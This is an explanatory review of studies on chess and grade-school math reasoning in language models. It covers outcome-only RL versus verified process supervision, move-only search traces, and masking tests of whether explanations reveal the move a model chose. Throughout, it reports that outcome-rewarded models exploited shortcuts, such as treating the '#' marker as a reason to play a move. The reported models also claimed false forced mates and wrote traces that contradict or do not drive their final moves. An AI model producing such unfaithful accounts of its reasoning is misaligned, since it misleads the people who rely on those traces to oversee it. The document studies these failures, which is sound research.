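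Outcome-only RL made the win rates in the traces less accurate and the final moves less consistent with them, while VPS improved both. Under outcome-only RL, accuracy in naming the captured piece and its square fell from 39.9% to 21.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 46.3% to 12.0% in the Llama model, while VPS raised it to 61.5% and 52.3%, respectively. Outcome-only RL did increase coverage in both models, and it improved Qwen3-8B's identification of checks from 65.1% to 93.6%.

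Some of the damage may come from missing claims rather than false ones. Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. If the Llama model's stated win rates stayed as accurate as they were after SFT, leaving out the win rate in about 59% of cases would be enough to raise the average error from 34.6 to 73.2 points. Missing win rates could also affect the consistency figure. The researchers conclude that nearly 70% of the Llama model's moves contradict its own win rates, but a move can't contradict win rates that the trace doesn't state.

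Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B make this explanation more plausible. After outcome-only RL, its win-rate error was 100 points, the maximum, and its consistency was zero. A model that had stopped writing usable win rates would get the same scores. Failing to write usable win rates still makes the analysis harder for a reader to check, but it is a different failure from arguing for one move and playing another.

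Qwen3-4B also gives the clearest evidence that models with similar move accuracy can differ greatly in the consistency of their traces. With outcome-only RL, it chose the correct move 54.6% of the time and had 0% consistency. With VPS, the figures were 54.4% and 96.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter version was similar, with 51.4% accuracy and almost no consistency after outcome-only RL, compared with 52.2% and 97.9% after VPS. Win-rate claims also became inaccurate sooner in the smaller models. The error passed 90 points by step 80 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, by step 100 in Qwen3-4B and by step 200 in Qwen3-8B. The 45.2 points in the table for Qwen3-8B must therefore come from an earlier stage of training or a different run, and may understate how much its traces eventually deteriorated.

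Better traces improved play only a little. Compared with outcome-only RL, VPS gave a rating 36 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 74 points higher for the Llama model, but one point lower for Qwen3-4B. If these models worked out their moves from the written analysis, a large improvement in the analysis should have helped more.

### Three AI judges at equal accuracy

Kim and colleagues also compared VPS with a version trained without SFT that wrote its reasoning freely and was rewarded only for its format and final move. Their program could not extract claims from free prose, so they used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to score the traces from 1 to 5. To keep better play from influencing the scores, they used a VPS checkpoint whose move accuracy matched the other model's.

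| Measure | Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | Qwen3-8B, VPS | Llama 8B, outcome-only | Llama 8B, VPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move accuracy | 50.7% | 50.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Relevance | 2.50 | 2.86 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| Completeness | 2.30 | 3.24 | 1.86 | 3.32 |
| Clarity | 2.43 | 3.75 | 1.99 | 3.39 |
| Fluency | 3.10 | 3.83 | 3.16 | 3.73 |

All three judges preferred the VPS traces overall, though they differed in strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a fluency score of 2 or less to 76% of Qwen3-8B's outcome-only traces and 21% of its VPS traces, largely because the outcome-only traces were repetitive.

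However, the scoring instructions favour the VPS format. The judges were to give higher clarity scores for named moves, continuations and win rates, and to look for several candidates with some analysis of each when scoring completeness. The VPS template supplies all of these. For relevance and completeness, the judges were explicitly told not to check whether the numbers were accurate. The advantage of VPS was smaller for relevance, which depends more on choosing sensible candidates and saying something specific about the position.

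The comparison also changes the format as well as the checks, because only the VPS model had SFT on the template. A model trained with SFT and outcome-only RL would have shown how much each contributed to the advantage. The program's own measurements in the previous table separate the two, so they are the better evidence for the effect of checking claims.

### Reading "#" as checkmate and other shortcuts

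The published traces suggest how a model can find good moves without much analysis. Kim and colleagues used a prompt from Hwang and colleagues that lists the legal moves and marks any mating move with a #. In some traces, the stated reason for the move is the #, which supports the suspicion that models use it as a shortcut.

Models trained with SFT and outcome-only RL developed a related pattern of choosing a check and labeling it a forced win. In one position, the model outputs Rd1+ with a forced mate in 10 and a win rate of "over 99.99%", although no such mate exists. In another, it labels both Qxf6+ and Rg8+ as mate in 10, with almost the same analysis for each. The reward depends only on the move, so a false mate claim is not penalized, and a check is often the right move in puzzles.

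The models also repeated candidates. One trace lists the rook move Rf1+ twice with identical continuations, as if they were two different moves. The average number of different candidates in Qwen3-8B's traces fell from 2.2 to 1.6 during outcome-only RL, while VPS raised it to 3.1. Kim and colleagues count only the first analysis of a repeated move when they measure accuracy, so that a model can't improve its score by repeating a move it evaluates accurately.

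VPS leaves the move notation in the prompt, so a model can report checks by copying if the list of legal moves marks them with a plus sign, as SAN normally does. After VPS, Qwen3-8B identified checks correctly 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy on captures was only 61.5%. SAN marks a capture with an x and the square but doesn't name the captured piece, so the model has to find it on the board. The high score for checks may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model tracks the position. Giving the legal moves in UCI would test this, although training worked much worse that way for Hwang and colleagues.

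The published VPS traces have mistakes too. One includes a capture that doesn't happen, and another gives nearly the same evaluation to different moves. The researchers chose these traces for illustration, as they did the other samples, so they show that a shortcut occurs but not how often.

### Token limits and long traces

The form of a shortcut also depended on how much the model could write. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for the move only, without SFT, and varied the maximum length of its output:

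- **2,048 tokens.** The model often went through legal moves one after another without analysing them. Traces of 256 to 512 tokens had an accuracy of 86%, while those over 1,024 tokens had 27%.
- **1,024 tokens.** Traces shrank to about 200 tokens, and overall accuracy was similar.
- **512 tokens.** Training did not converge, although the traces that the model learned under the 1,024-token limit would easily have fitted. It seems to have needed the extra room to discover a successful approach.

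Kim and colleagues suggest that long traces reflect confusion instead of deeper reasoning. The correlation between length and accuracy is −0.44 with the 2,048-token limit and −0.36 with the 1,024-token limit, but neither figure is adjusted for the difficulty of the position.

Harder positions could produce the same pattern by themselves. Suppose half the positions contain a move marked #, and the model finds it 90% of the time with a trace of 300 tokens. In the other half, it examines many moves, writes 1,200 tokens and is right 25% of the time. Short traces would then be correct far more often than long ones, even if writing less on the hard positions would make the model do worse. This is a serious possibility because the # is visible in the list of legal moves, which makes those positions both easy and quick to solve.

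Researchers could control for difficulty simply by comparing long and short traces on puzzles with similar ratings. Comparing several outputs for the same position would be better. If the longer outputs were usually wrong, difficulty could not explain it, though a model might still write more after making an error for some other reason.

The experiment with token limits provides some evidence independent of this correlation. Halving the limit from 2,048 to 1,024 tokens made the traces much shorter but didn't change overall accuracy much. Since the positions were no easier, most of the extra text under the higher limit evidently did little to improve the moves. Length is therefore a poor sign of careful reasoning here, though the experiment doesn't show that long traces cause mistakes.

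### The same pattern in school mathematics

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Here a program can check the arithmetic in each step and whether the final answer agrees with the trace. The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without earlier training in reasoning.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic in steps | Consistency |
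|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.8% | 66.9% | 85.1% |
| SFT and outcome-only RL | 72.1% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| SFT and VPS | 72.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% |

Outcome-only RL again improved the answers while the steps got worse, although the decline in arithmetic was modest. The pattern is therefore probably not just a product of chess puzzles or SAN. But in GSM8K, as in chess, simple rules can check the steps, and this is the similarity that matters most for VPS. The method would be much harder to apply to a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, where no program can check many of the claims.

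Oddly, the model did better on answers while doing worse on arithmetic. It may have learned to rely less on the written calculations to reach answers, or it may have still done the important calculations correctly and made more mistakes elsewhere. We can't tell which from the averages.

### Rewards that are also the measurements

VPS most improves the quantities it rewards. Consistency, for example, is one of the seven claim scores used in training and also one of the main results. A consistency score near 98% shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasons better in ways the program doesn't check.

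A further experiment on GSM8K shows that gains can be largely limited to the quantity rewarded. Training with only the arithmetic check raised correct arithmetic from 63.8% to 90.6%, but consistency barely changed, from 82.1% to 81.7%. Training with only the consistency check raised consistency to 86.5% and correct arithmetic to 86.3%, so some improvement extended beyond the rewarded quantity. With both checks, the model reached 90.5% for correct arithmetic and 88.9% for consistency.

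In chess, coverage is a more independent measure because it isn't one of the seven claim scores. It roughly doubled compared with SFT alone, which suggests that VPS models consider better candidates. But coverage may not be entirely independent, since checking win rates and continuations requires engine analysis of the candidate, and the engine's top moves are most likely to have it.

The program also checks only what the template includes. In the example position, Black's own pawns trap the king, but the template has no place for that fact. A VPS trace can give the right move, the right number of moves to mate and the right win rate without explaining why the move works, so a student would learn less from it than from one good sentence of explanation.

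The claims may not depend on one another either. A VPS trace presents them as steps in a calculation, where a continuation leads to an evaluation, the evaluation to a win rate, and the win rate to a choice. But the reward for continuations stayed below 0.05 throughout training, while the scores for pawn evaluations improved steadily to about 0.30 on new positions. The model apparently did not get its evaluations by playing out the line correctly. It may have learned to predict them directly from the position, much as Ruoss and colleagues' network does, and to write the line as a separate guess.

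A model can also choose its move first and then write true and consistent claims about it. To pass every check, it would only need to include that move among its candidates, describe it correctly and give it the highest win rate. The sample trace fits this account as well as real deliberation, because its first candidate is also its final choice. If the training traces usually put the engine's best move first, the model in effect chooses its move when it names the first candidate, before writing any evaluation.

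## Reasoning written as moves instead of words: small models trained from scratch

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at New York University, trained small models on nothing but chess moves. Each model's reasoning trace is a list of possible continuations, so a program can replay every step. Kim and colleagues, whose models reasoned in prose, had to teach them a template before a program could check their claims.

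Researchers had trained models on written-out searches before. In *Beyond A\** (2024), transformers learned from logs of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solving mazes. When training data was scarce, models that wrote out the search before the path did much better than models that gave only the path. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to chess, with search trees built from Stockfish-annotated positions. In the New York traces, by contrast, the moves come from a network's own guesses, and the text contains no evaluations.

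### Three stages of training

The models come in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, they learned to predict the next token in records of human games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its start square, its end square, and a flag for features such as check or castling. The vocabulary has 81 tokens.

The prompt is the record of the game so far, with no FEN and no list of legal moves, so the model must infer the position of every piece from the moves. Li and colleagues removed any game that passed through a position in their puzzle sets, so the model could not have memorized those exact positions, though it could still rely on memory of familiar patterns.

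The models then learned to write traces through SFT on 33,000 puzzles, and were then trained by RL with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. During RL, the model writes one trace and plays its first move. If the move is correct, the program plays the opponent's reply and the model chooses again. The reward is 1 if every move in the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. In one published puzzle, Black has to find four moves in a row, the second of which gives up the queen, and a mistake on any of them makes the reward 0.

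The starting point matters with such a strict reward, because GRPO needs at least one success in each group of eight outputs. A model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and at a 1% success rate this rises to 92%.

### From sampled continuations to a written tree

To make the SFT traces, the researchers used a pretrained model with 200 million parameters:

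1. The model samples eight first moves for the position.
2. From each first move, it plays on for both sides about eight times. The lines average about five half-moves.
3. A program discards illegal moves and merges lines that start the same way into a tree.
4. The program writes the tree out depth first, which means that it finishes one branch before it starts the next.
5. Stockfish picks the best of the sampled lines, and this line becomes the answer that follows the trace.

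Suppose the model samples only three lines in the example position, where White can mate with a1a8:

`Ra1d1 Ph7h6 Rd1d8+`

`Ra1a8#`

`Ra1d1 Pg7g6 Rd1d8+`

The first and third lines both start with the rook move to d1, so they share a branch:

```
position
├── Ra1d1
│   ├── Ph7h6 ── Rd1d8+
│   └── Pg7g6 ── Rd1d8+
└── Ra1a8#
```

Written depth first, with a slash between lines, the trace is:

`Ra1d1 Ph7h6 Rd1d8+ / Ra1d1 Pg7g6 Rd1d8+ / Ra1a8#`

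The answer is `Ra1a8#`. The merging has brought the two similar lines together, and the text repeats their shared first move.

In every SFT example, the answer is one of the lines in the trace, so the models learn from the start to play a move they have listed. But the trace contains no reason for the choice, such as that the king escapes to h7 after the first line or that the third line is better. Consistency in the usual sense therefore hardly applies, and the nearest equivalent is whether the model plays the best move it listed.

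The format also differs from the Best Line data of Dionisopoulos and colleagues, which gives a single engine line and no alternatives.

### What a program can check

| Question | Measure | Result for the small tree |
|---|---|---|
| Are the steps legal? | Replay each line on a board | All are legal |
| How good is each move? | (r − 1)/(n − 1), where Stockfish ranks the move r among n legal moves | a1a8 scores 0, the best possible |
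| Did the model consider the right move? | Look for it among the first moves | Yes |
| Did the model commit to its best candidate? | Compare the rank of the move it played with the ranks of those it listed | Yes, if it plays a1a8 |
| How deep was the search? | Length of the longest line | 3 half-moves |
| How wide was it for its depth? | Number of lines divided by depth | 3/3 = 1 |

A trace published by Li and colleagues shows why it helps to have several measures. It is White's turn in this position:

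```
8  r . b q k b . r
7  p p . . . p . p
6  . . n . . . p .
5  . . . n . . N .
4  . . . p . . . .
3  . . P . . Q . .
2  P P . . . P P P
1  R N B . K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's queen can give checkmate by taking the pawn on f7, because the knight on g5 protects the queen there. The model's trace has fourteen lines that start with six different moves. Three of these lines consist of the mating move alone, and the model plays it.

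Some of the other lines are wrong. In two of them, White retreats the knight to h3 and then takes on f7 with the queen, which the trace marks as checkmate. It isn't, because the knight no longer protects the queen and Black's king can capture it. One of these two lines continues with a black knight capturing the queen, which could not happen after a real checkmate. Another line starts with White castling, but two half-moves later it has White moving Black's knight from c6.

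A legality check catches the second kind of error but not the first, because taking on f7 is legal after the knight retreats. Detecting the false mate requires checking the flag. None of these errors affected the answer, which doesn't depend on any line with the knight on h3.

The web page *Play Chess Against a Reasoning LLM* lets people play against a 680-million-parameter version that has had SFT but no RL. It warns that the model's reasoning occasionally leads to an illegal move, in which case the program plays a random legal one.

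### Wider search, but hardly deeper

Li and colleagues tracked how the traces of a 20-million- and a 50-million-parameter model changed during RL. The search trees in these traces grew wider relative to their depth, while their maximum depth stayed about the same. By Stockfish's ranking, both the model's own moves and the replies it predicted for the opponent improved, though its own moves improved more. The traces included the right move more often, and the models more often chose the best candidate they had listed. They also returned to earlier lines more often instead of finishing one branch at a time.

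Kim and colleagues' outcome-only models also listed more of the engine's top moves after RL, although other claims in their traces got worse. The number of different candidates fell in Qwen3-8B but rose in the 20-million-parameter model, probably because SFT had taught the small models to list many first moves, while Kim and colleagues' template had room for only three.

Longer continuations remained difficult. Li and colleagues describe this as a problem with lines longer than five moves, but their measurements suggest it starts sooner. They tested whether a trace contained the first one, two, three or four half-moves of the solution, and accepted any legal reply by the opponent, so a trace could pass the four-half-move test with just two correct moves by the solver, in the right order. Even after 1,000 steps of RL, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces passed.

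The model may still be able to look further ahead than the lines it writes. The lines in its SFT data averaged about five half-moves, so it learned to stop early. RL put little pressure on it to write longer lines, because it sees the opponent's actual reply before choosing its next move and can find the second move of a solution then, even if the trace didn't contain it. Training on longer lines would help show whether the model is unable to calculate further or has only learned to write short lines.

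### One attempt and sixteen attempts

A model that samples its outputs may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model solves puzzle x with probability p_x, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[1-(1-p_x)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of puzzles the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The table gives both figures, taken from pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, for some of the released models after SFT with traces and before RL.

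| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.23 billion | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| 50 million | 4.6 billion | 18.4% | 60.9% |
| 50 million | 41 billion | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

If the largest of these models had a 43.4% chance of solving each puzzle on each attempt, it would solve almost all of them within sixteen attempts. Instead, all sixteen attempts fail on 18.6% of the puzzles, so its success rate must be close to zero on many puzzles and well above the average on others.

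SFT without traces raised pass@1 but not pass@8 or pass@16. In some cases pass@8 and pass@16 were nearly the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the samples lacked useful variety. SFT with traces raised all three. One plausible reason is that each new trace gives the model different candidate moves to consider before it chooses. The two training sets had the same number of puzzles, but the one with traces had far more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a trace before the move.

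RL raised pass@1 throughout. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. To see how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls, suppose a model solves one puzzle 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 100% and 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 47.5% to 50.5%, but average pass@16 falls from 78% to 57%, because the model now rarely solves the harder puzzle even in 16 attempts.

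*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable under certain assumptions. It treats RL as reweighting the strategies that a model uses across many problems. Once those strategies are specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The loss reduces average pass@16 only if it is large enough on hard problems, so the 20-million-parameter model's gain is not a counterexample.

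Pretraining strongly affected what RL could achieve. Across 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, the models that best predicted human moves before fine-tuning also had the highest pass@1 after RL. For ten versions of the 20-million-parameter model, Li and colleagues extrapolated the learning curves and estimated ceilings between 12% and 47%, with higher ceilings after better pretraining. This supports Hwang and colleagues' suspicion that their models stalled because they had seen too little chess before RL. The evidence is stronger than theirs because Li and colleagues varied the amount of chess directly.

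### Three kinds of change in the choice of move

Averages such as pass@16 don't reveal which moves RL made more likely. To find out, Li and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RL. One trace is not enough for this, because the model's choice can depend on which lines it happens to have written. They therefore sampled 128 traces per puzzle and averaged the move probabilities:

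$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}\pi(a\mid s,r_k)$$

Here π(a|s, r_k) is the probability of move a in position s after trace r_k. Suppose the right move has a 90% chance after six of the traces and no chance after the other 122. Its average probability over all 128 traces is 6 × 0.9/128, or about 4%. Someone who looked at only one trace would most likely conclude that the model never plays the right move.

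Li and colleagues then sorted the positions by what happened to the right move. Three kinds of change matter most:

- **Amplifying a preferred correct move.** The right move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- **Raising a rare correct move.** The right move had a probability below 5% and entered the top three.
- **Reinforcing a wrong move.** The right move stayed outside the top three, and the wrong move that the model had liked best became more likely.

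On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, the other two changes became more common. In one puzzle rated above 2400, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many candidates but left little for the right move, b6e3. Over 750 steps of RL, b6e3 became the most likely move, though the wrong move b6b4 kept a substantial share. This mixture explains how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 does not, since gains on some hard puzzles can cancel losses on others.

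These results bear on a dispute about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more decisive. If RL only sharpened the earlier policy, every probability would change by the same rule:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

An α above 1 makes likely moves likelier. With α = 1.35, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 68%, 26% and 6%. Sharpening alone never changes the moves' order. For the 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps, 1.35 was the best single value, but it accounted for only 17% of the measured difference between the two policies. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also rejects, for every pair of models it covers, the idea that a problem's success rate after RL depends only on its success rate before.

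However, the model could already find some moves that count as "rare". A move with a probability of 4%, for example, turns up at least once in sixteen attempts 48% of the time. The estimates are also noisy near the cut-off. With 128 traces, a true probability of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points if each trace makes the model either certain to play the move or certain not to. The analysis therefore shows that RL can make a seldom-played move common, which is more than sharpening, but it doesn't show that RL creates moves the model could never have found.

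### Whether the listed lines decide the move

Move-only traces let researchers measure, without an AI judge, parts of reasoning that are hard to assess in prose, such as the quality of the opponent replies a model predicts. But the traces contain no explanations, and Li and colleagues warn that the 81-token vocabulary and exact checking limit how far the results apply to natural language. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and again found that better pretraining predicted better results after RL. That experiment measured only the answers, so it doesn't show that written mathematical reasoning changes the way the chess trees did.

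Checking the lines also doesn't show whether they caused the move. As with Kim and colleagues' traces, the model may choose the move first and write the lines afterwards. During RL, it could then get better at both including the right move in the trace and committing to it, without comparing any lines.

In the 50-million-parameter model, RL made the choice of moves much less varied but left the text of the traces almost as varied as before. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, fell from 1.370 to 0.705 for the move choice but only from 0.536 to 0.492 for the tokens in the traces. This could be because the model now relies less on the trace, or because most traces now include the right move and the model has learned to pick it out.

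Experiments with mazes are a reason to take the first possibility seriously. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), transformers trained from scratch on A\* traces, including the models from *Beyond A\**, often produced a correct path after an invalid trace. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed high even for models trained on irrelevant traces from other problems. Outcome-based RL then improved those models' answers, but the validity of their traces remained very low.

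The chess models had relevant traces and may depend on them more. A first test is to compare the move probabilities across the 128 traces for each puzzle. If they hardly differ, the lines in the traces can't matter much. A more direct test would be to delete the winning line from a trace and see whether the model still plays that line's first move. Other researchers can try both tests, since Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* provides 680 checkpoints from 28 of the RL runs.

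## Hiding the move and asking whether the explanation still identifies it

The New York models wrote moves without reasons. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) studied the opposite case. It removed the moves from prose explanations and tested whether the remaining words still identified the model's choice. If a reason is specific to one move, a reader who can see the board should be able to work out which move it supports. The test therefore measures consistency, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues had used an AI judge to assess. Parfenova treats consistency as an indirect sign of faithfulness.

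Parfenova used 200 Lichess puzzles rated 500 to 2000, all from endgames (late in the game, with few pieces left). None of the models had been fine-tuned for chess. Parfenova asked six of them for a move with a brief explanation, a calculation or an explanation suitable for teaching, but most of the tests use only the explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Depending on the style of explanation, GPT-4.1-mini's move was legal in 42–59% of the puzzles and correct in 7–9.5%.

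### Masking and decoding

Parfenova calls the measure move recoverability. It takes four steps:

1. A model receives a position and returns a move and an explanation.
2. A program masks the explanation by deleting move notation and other direct mentions of the move.
3. A second model, the decoder, receives the position and the masked explanation and names the move it thinks the text supports, followed by its next guesses.
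4. The decoder's answer counts as a success for the chosen move if it matches what the first model played. It counts as a success for the correct move if it matches the puzzle's solution.

Suppose the model chooses h2h3 in the position from the first section, where White can give mate with a1a8. The table shows an invented explanation without a mask and under two of the masks.

| Mask | What the program removes | What is left |
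|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | "The best move is h2h3. The king on g1 is stuck behind its own pawns, so White pushes a pawn to give it a way out." |
| Strict | Move notation and direct mentions of the move | "The king on g1 is stuck behind its own pawns, so White pushes a pawn to give it a way out." |
| Maximal | Also squares, promotion terms and phrases that describe the move | "The king is stuck behind its own pawns and needs a way out." |

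Without a mask, the decoder can copy h2h3. Under the strict mask, six pawn moves fit the text, because each opens a square for the king. A decoder that picked at random among the six would name h2h3 first one time in six and include it in its first three answers half the time. Under the maximal mask, the king move g1f1 also fits, since the king could then move to e2. A decoder that played well but ignored the text would answer a1a8, the correct move but not the chosen one.

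The two targets also differ in Parfenova's published example, where the model chose e5e6 and the solution was d5e4. The decoder recovered e5e6, the model's move, from the masked explanation.

### Recovering the chosen move and the correct move

The table shows how often the decoder's first answer matched each target under strict masking, across all 200 puzzles. The ranges cover the three styles.

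| Decoder | Chosen move | Correct move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7–8% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

GPT-4.1-mini recovered the chosen move about equally often from the calculations and the brief explanations, although the calculations averaged 146 words and the brief explanations 44.

Parfenova considers the gap between the two targets the robust result, but most of it follows from how badly GPT-4.1-mini played. More than 90% of the model's explanations accompany a wrong move, so a decoder that always recovered the chosen move would name the correct one less than 10% of the time. The low figures for the correct move are therefore largely predictable from the model's accuracy and are weak evidence about the explanations themselves.

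The difference between decoders is more informative. GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own explanations, and a model that sees the same position twice may well choose the same move twice, whatever the masked text contains. This could account for most of its 38–40%. Running GPT-4.1-mini on the positions without any explanation would have shown whether it does, but Parfenova ran that control only for Llama and Qwen.

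### Why the test needs controls

The controls use about 150 explanations, one in each of the three styles for each of 50 puzzles. The table gives the share of first answers that matched each target.

| What the decoder receives | Llama, chosen | Llama, correct | Qwen, chosen | Qwen, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
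| Position and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Position and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Position and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 11.3% | 73.7% | 11.3% |

The position-only control is necessary because a decoder can find a move without help from the text. Llama recovered the chosen move in 4.7% of cases from the position alone and in 7.3% with a strictly masked explanation. The explanation therefore accounts for at most the difference, about four cases out of 150, and Parfenova's confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Leaving the notation in raised the figure to 68%, so almost all of the decoder's gain from the full text came from explicit mentions of the move.

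The random explanation, taken from another puzzle, controls for the general effect of chess prose, which might prompt a decoder to answer in the right format or to prefer common endgame moves. It seems to have made Llama worse, with a recovery rate of 0.7%. Masked explanations led to about 11 successes for every one with random explanations, so they look more useful against this control than against the position alone. If any added text distracts the decoder, the random explanation is the fairer control for judging what the masked explanations contain, though the position-only control is better for judging whether a reader gains anything from them.

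Other researchers had worked out the reasons for such controls on simpler tasks. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tested how well a second model could predict a first model's answer from its explanation. They subtracted the second model's accuracy without the explanation, and they also ran it on the explanation alone. If it could name the answer from that, they classed the explanation as leaking. Their score averages the gain over the two groups:

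$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

where Δ is the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the question. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 mislead the reader and lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 30 points, but the score is (40 − 10)/2, or 15.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault. They estimate that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Chess commentary is similar, since annotators normally name the move they explain. Unlike masking, grouping explanations by leakage leaves the text unchanged.

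A second model can also agree with the first for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used text-classification tasks and chose test cases so that the first model was wrong in half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the first model's answers 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors that saw neither explanations nor examples matched more than 70%, so they shared at least 40% of the first model's errors. This overlap is likely to be larger when GPT-4.1-mini decodes its own text.

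### Scoring every legal move

Parfenova's second test doesn't require a decoder to write an answer. A scoring model receives the position, with or without an explanation, followed by the words "Best move in UCI:". A program then reads off the probability the model assigns to each legal move. A move usually takes several tokens, so its score is a sum over them:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{j} \log P(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

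Suppose the scoring model splits a1a8 into the tokens "a1" and "a8", with a probability of 0.30 for the first and 0.20 for the second given the first. The whole move then has a probability of 0.06 and a score of −2.81. If the corresponding token probabilities for h2h3 are 0.10 and 0.50, that move has a probability of 0.05 and a score of −3.00, so it ranks below a1a8. If an explanation raised the probability of "h2" to 0.15 and nothing else changed, h2h3 would have a probability of 0.075 and rank above a1a8.

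Parfenova used Qwen2.5-32B to score all legal moves in the same 50 puzzles, again with GPT-4.1-mini's explanations. The table shows how often each target was among the three highest-scoring moves.

| Added to the position | Correct, brief | Correct, calculation | Correct, teaching | Chosen, brief | Chosen, calculation | Chosen, teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 40% | 36% | 22% | 16% | 22% |
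| Maximally masked explanation | 36% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 20% | 34% |
| Unmasked explanation | 36% | 38% | 36% | 52% | 42% | 60% |
| Explanation of another puzzle | 26% | 22% | 30% | 20% | 16% | 26% |

Masked explanations slightly raised the chosen move's ranking in every style but had no reliable effect on the correct move's ranking. Unmasked explanations raised the chosen move much further, probably as far as they could, because the ranked list contained only legal moves and some of the chosen moves were illegal. The unmasked figures of 52%, 42% and 60% nearly match GPT-4.1-mini's shares of legal moves on the full set, which were 53.5%, 41.5% and 58.5%. Evidently, when the chosen move was legal, the scoring model almost always ranked it near the top after reading its name.

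Explanations of other puzzles lowered the share of puzzles with the correct move in the top three by 16 percentage points for brief explanations and 18 for calculations, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. So irrelevant text affected the scoring model. Extra length alone can't explain the drop, because masked explanations also lengthened the prompt and had no such effect. But Parfenova doesn't describe the explanations from other puzzles as masked. If they still named squares and moves from another board, those strings may have become more probable regardless of the reasoning around them. Masking these explanations too would separate the effect of notation from the effect of reasoning.

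The smaller differences in the table are within the noise. When the model sees only the position, the figure for the correct move should not depend on the style of an explanation it never sees. Yet the figure varies from 36% to 42%, perhaps because the wording of the prompts differed. This variation is as large as any effect of masked text on the correct move.

Explanations were also no easier to decode when a scoring model ranked the correct move higher. Parfenova used scores from a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and found a recovery rate of 35% when the correct move ranked first, 32% when it ranked second or third, and 41% when it ranked fourth or fifth.

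### Familiar endgame vocabulary

Endgame books teach recurring ideas by name. A passed pawn, for instance, is one that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to the last row. In the opposition, two kings face each other with one square between them, which usually favours the side that doesn't have to move. Parfenova listed such terms, called motifs, and checked whether each explanation mentioned one that suited the type of endgame.

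| Endgame | Expected motif | Explanations | Chosen move recovered | Chosen move correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | Absent | 27 | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Pawns | Present | 93 | 54.8% | 14.0% |
| Rooks | Absent | 35 | 40.0% | 14.3% |
| Rooks | Present | 130 | 52.0% | 9.2% |

In both types of endgame, the hidden move was easier to identify from explanations that named an expected motif, but the moves were not reliably better. In endgames with queens and rooks, 97.9% of the explanations named an expected motif, but only 3.7% of the moves were correct. Naming an expected motif is therefore almost no evidence that a model has found the correct move.

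The increase in recovery is harder to interpret. These figures come from GPT-4.1-mini decoding its own text under the strict mask, which leaves the word "promotion" in place. In a pawn endgame with one pawn close to the last row, that word nearly identifies the move. The comparison also pools different positions, and those with easily described plans may also have obvious moves. Once Parfenova accounted for features such as rating, length and type of endgame, the link between motifs and recovery was small, and its confidence interval included zero.

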